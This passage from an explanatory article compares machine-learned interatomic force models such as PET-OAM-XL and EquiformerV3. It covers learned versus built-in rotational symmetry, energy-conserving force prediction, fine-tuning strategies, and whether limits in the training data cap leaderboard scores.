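PET-OAM-XL, by Filippo Bigi and colleagues, is a graph network that comes within 0.004 of the top score without built-in rotational symmetry. It learns the symmetry from augmented data instead, and its training took 3.6 times as many GPU-hours as EquiformerV3's. Among these models, built-in symmetry seems to have helped more by reducing training compute than by raising accuracy, though the two teams' methods also differed in many other ways.

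The larger difference in the table is between models that output forces directly, which score below 0.6 with or without rotation symmetry, and models that compute forces as the slope of a predicted energy, which score above 0.85. Directly predicted forces need not correspond to any energy, so a simulated molecule can gain or lose energy without any physical cause. Predicting heat conduction also requires second and third derivatives of the energy, which magnify any roughness in it. The newer models improved in other ways, including a smoother cut-off between neighbours and non-neighbours in EquiformerV3, so conserving energy does not explain the whole gap. But conservation of energy, like rotation symmetry, holds exactly, and it is much easier to build in.

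Developers have settled on a compromise, which is to impose energy conservation late in training. Liao and colleagues first train the network to output forces directly, which is faster, and then fine-tune it with forces derived from the energy. Kreiman and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with their plain transformer. The fine-tuned model conserved energy in simulations of five molecules, although this fine-tuning was less stable.

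Raising the highest feature order from 4 to 6 made EquiformerV3 more accurate on its training benchmark but hardly changed its leaderboard score. Liao and colleagues suspect that the training data now limit the score. If so, a better architecture of either kind would barely improve it, and the near-tie at the top is little evidence of which kind would win with more data.
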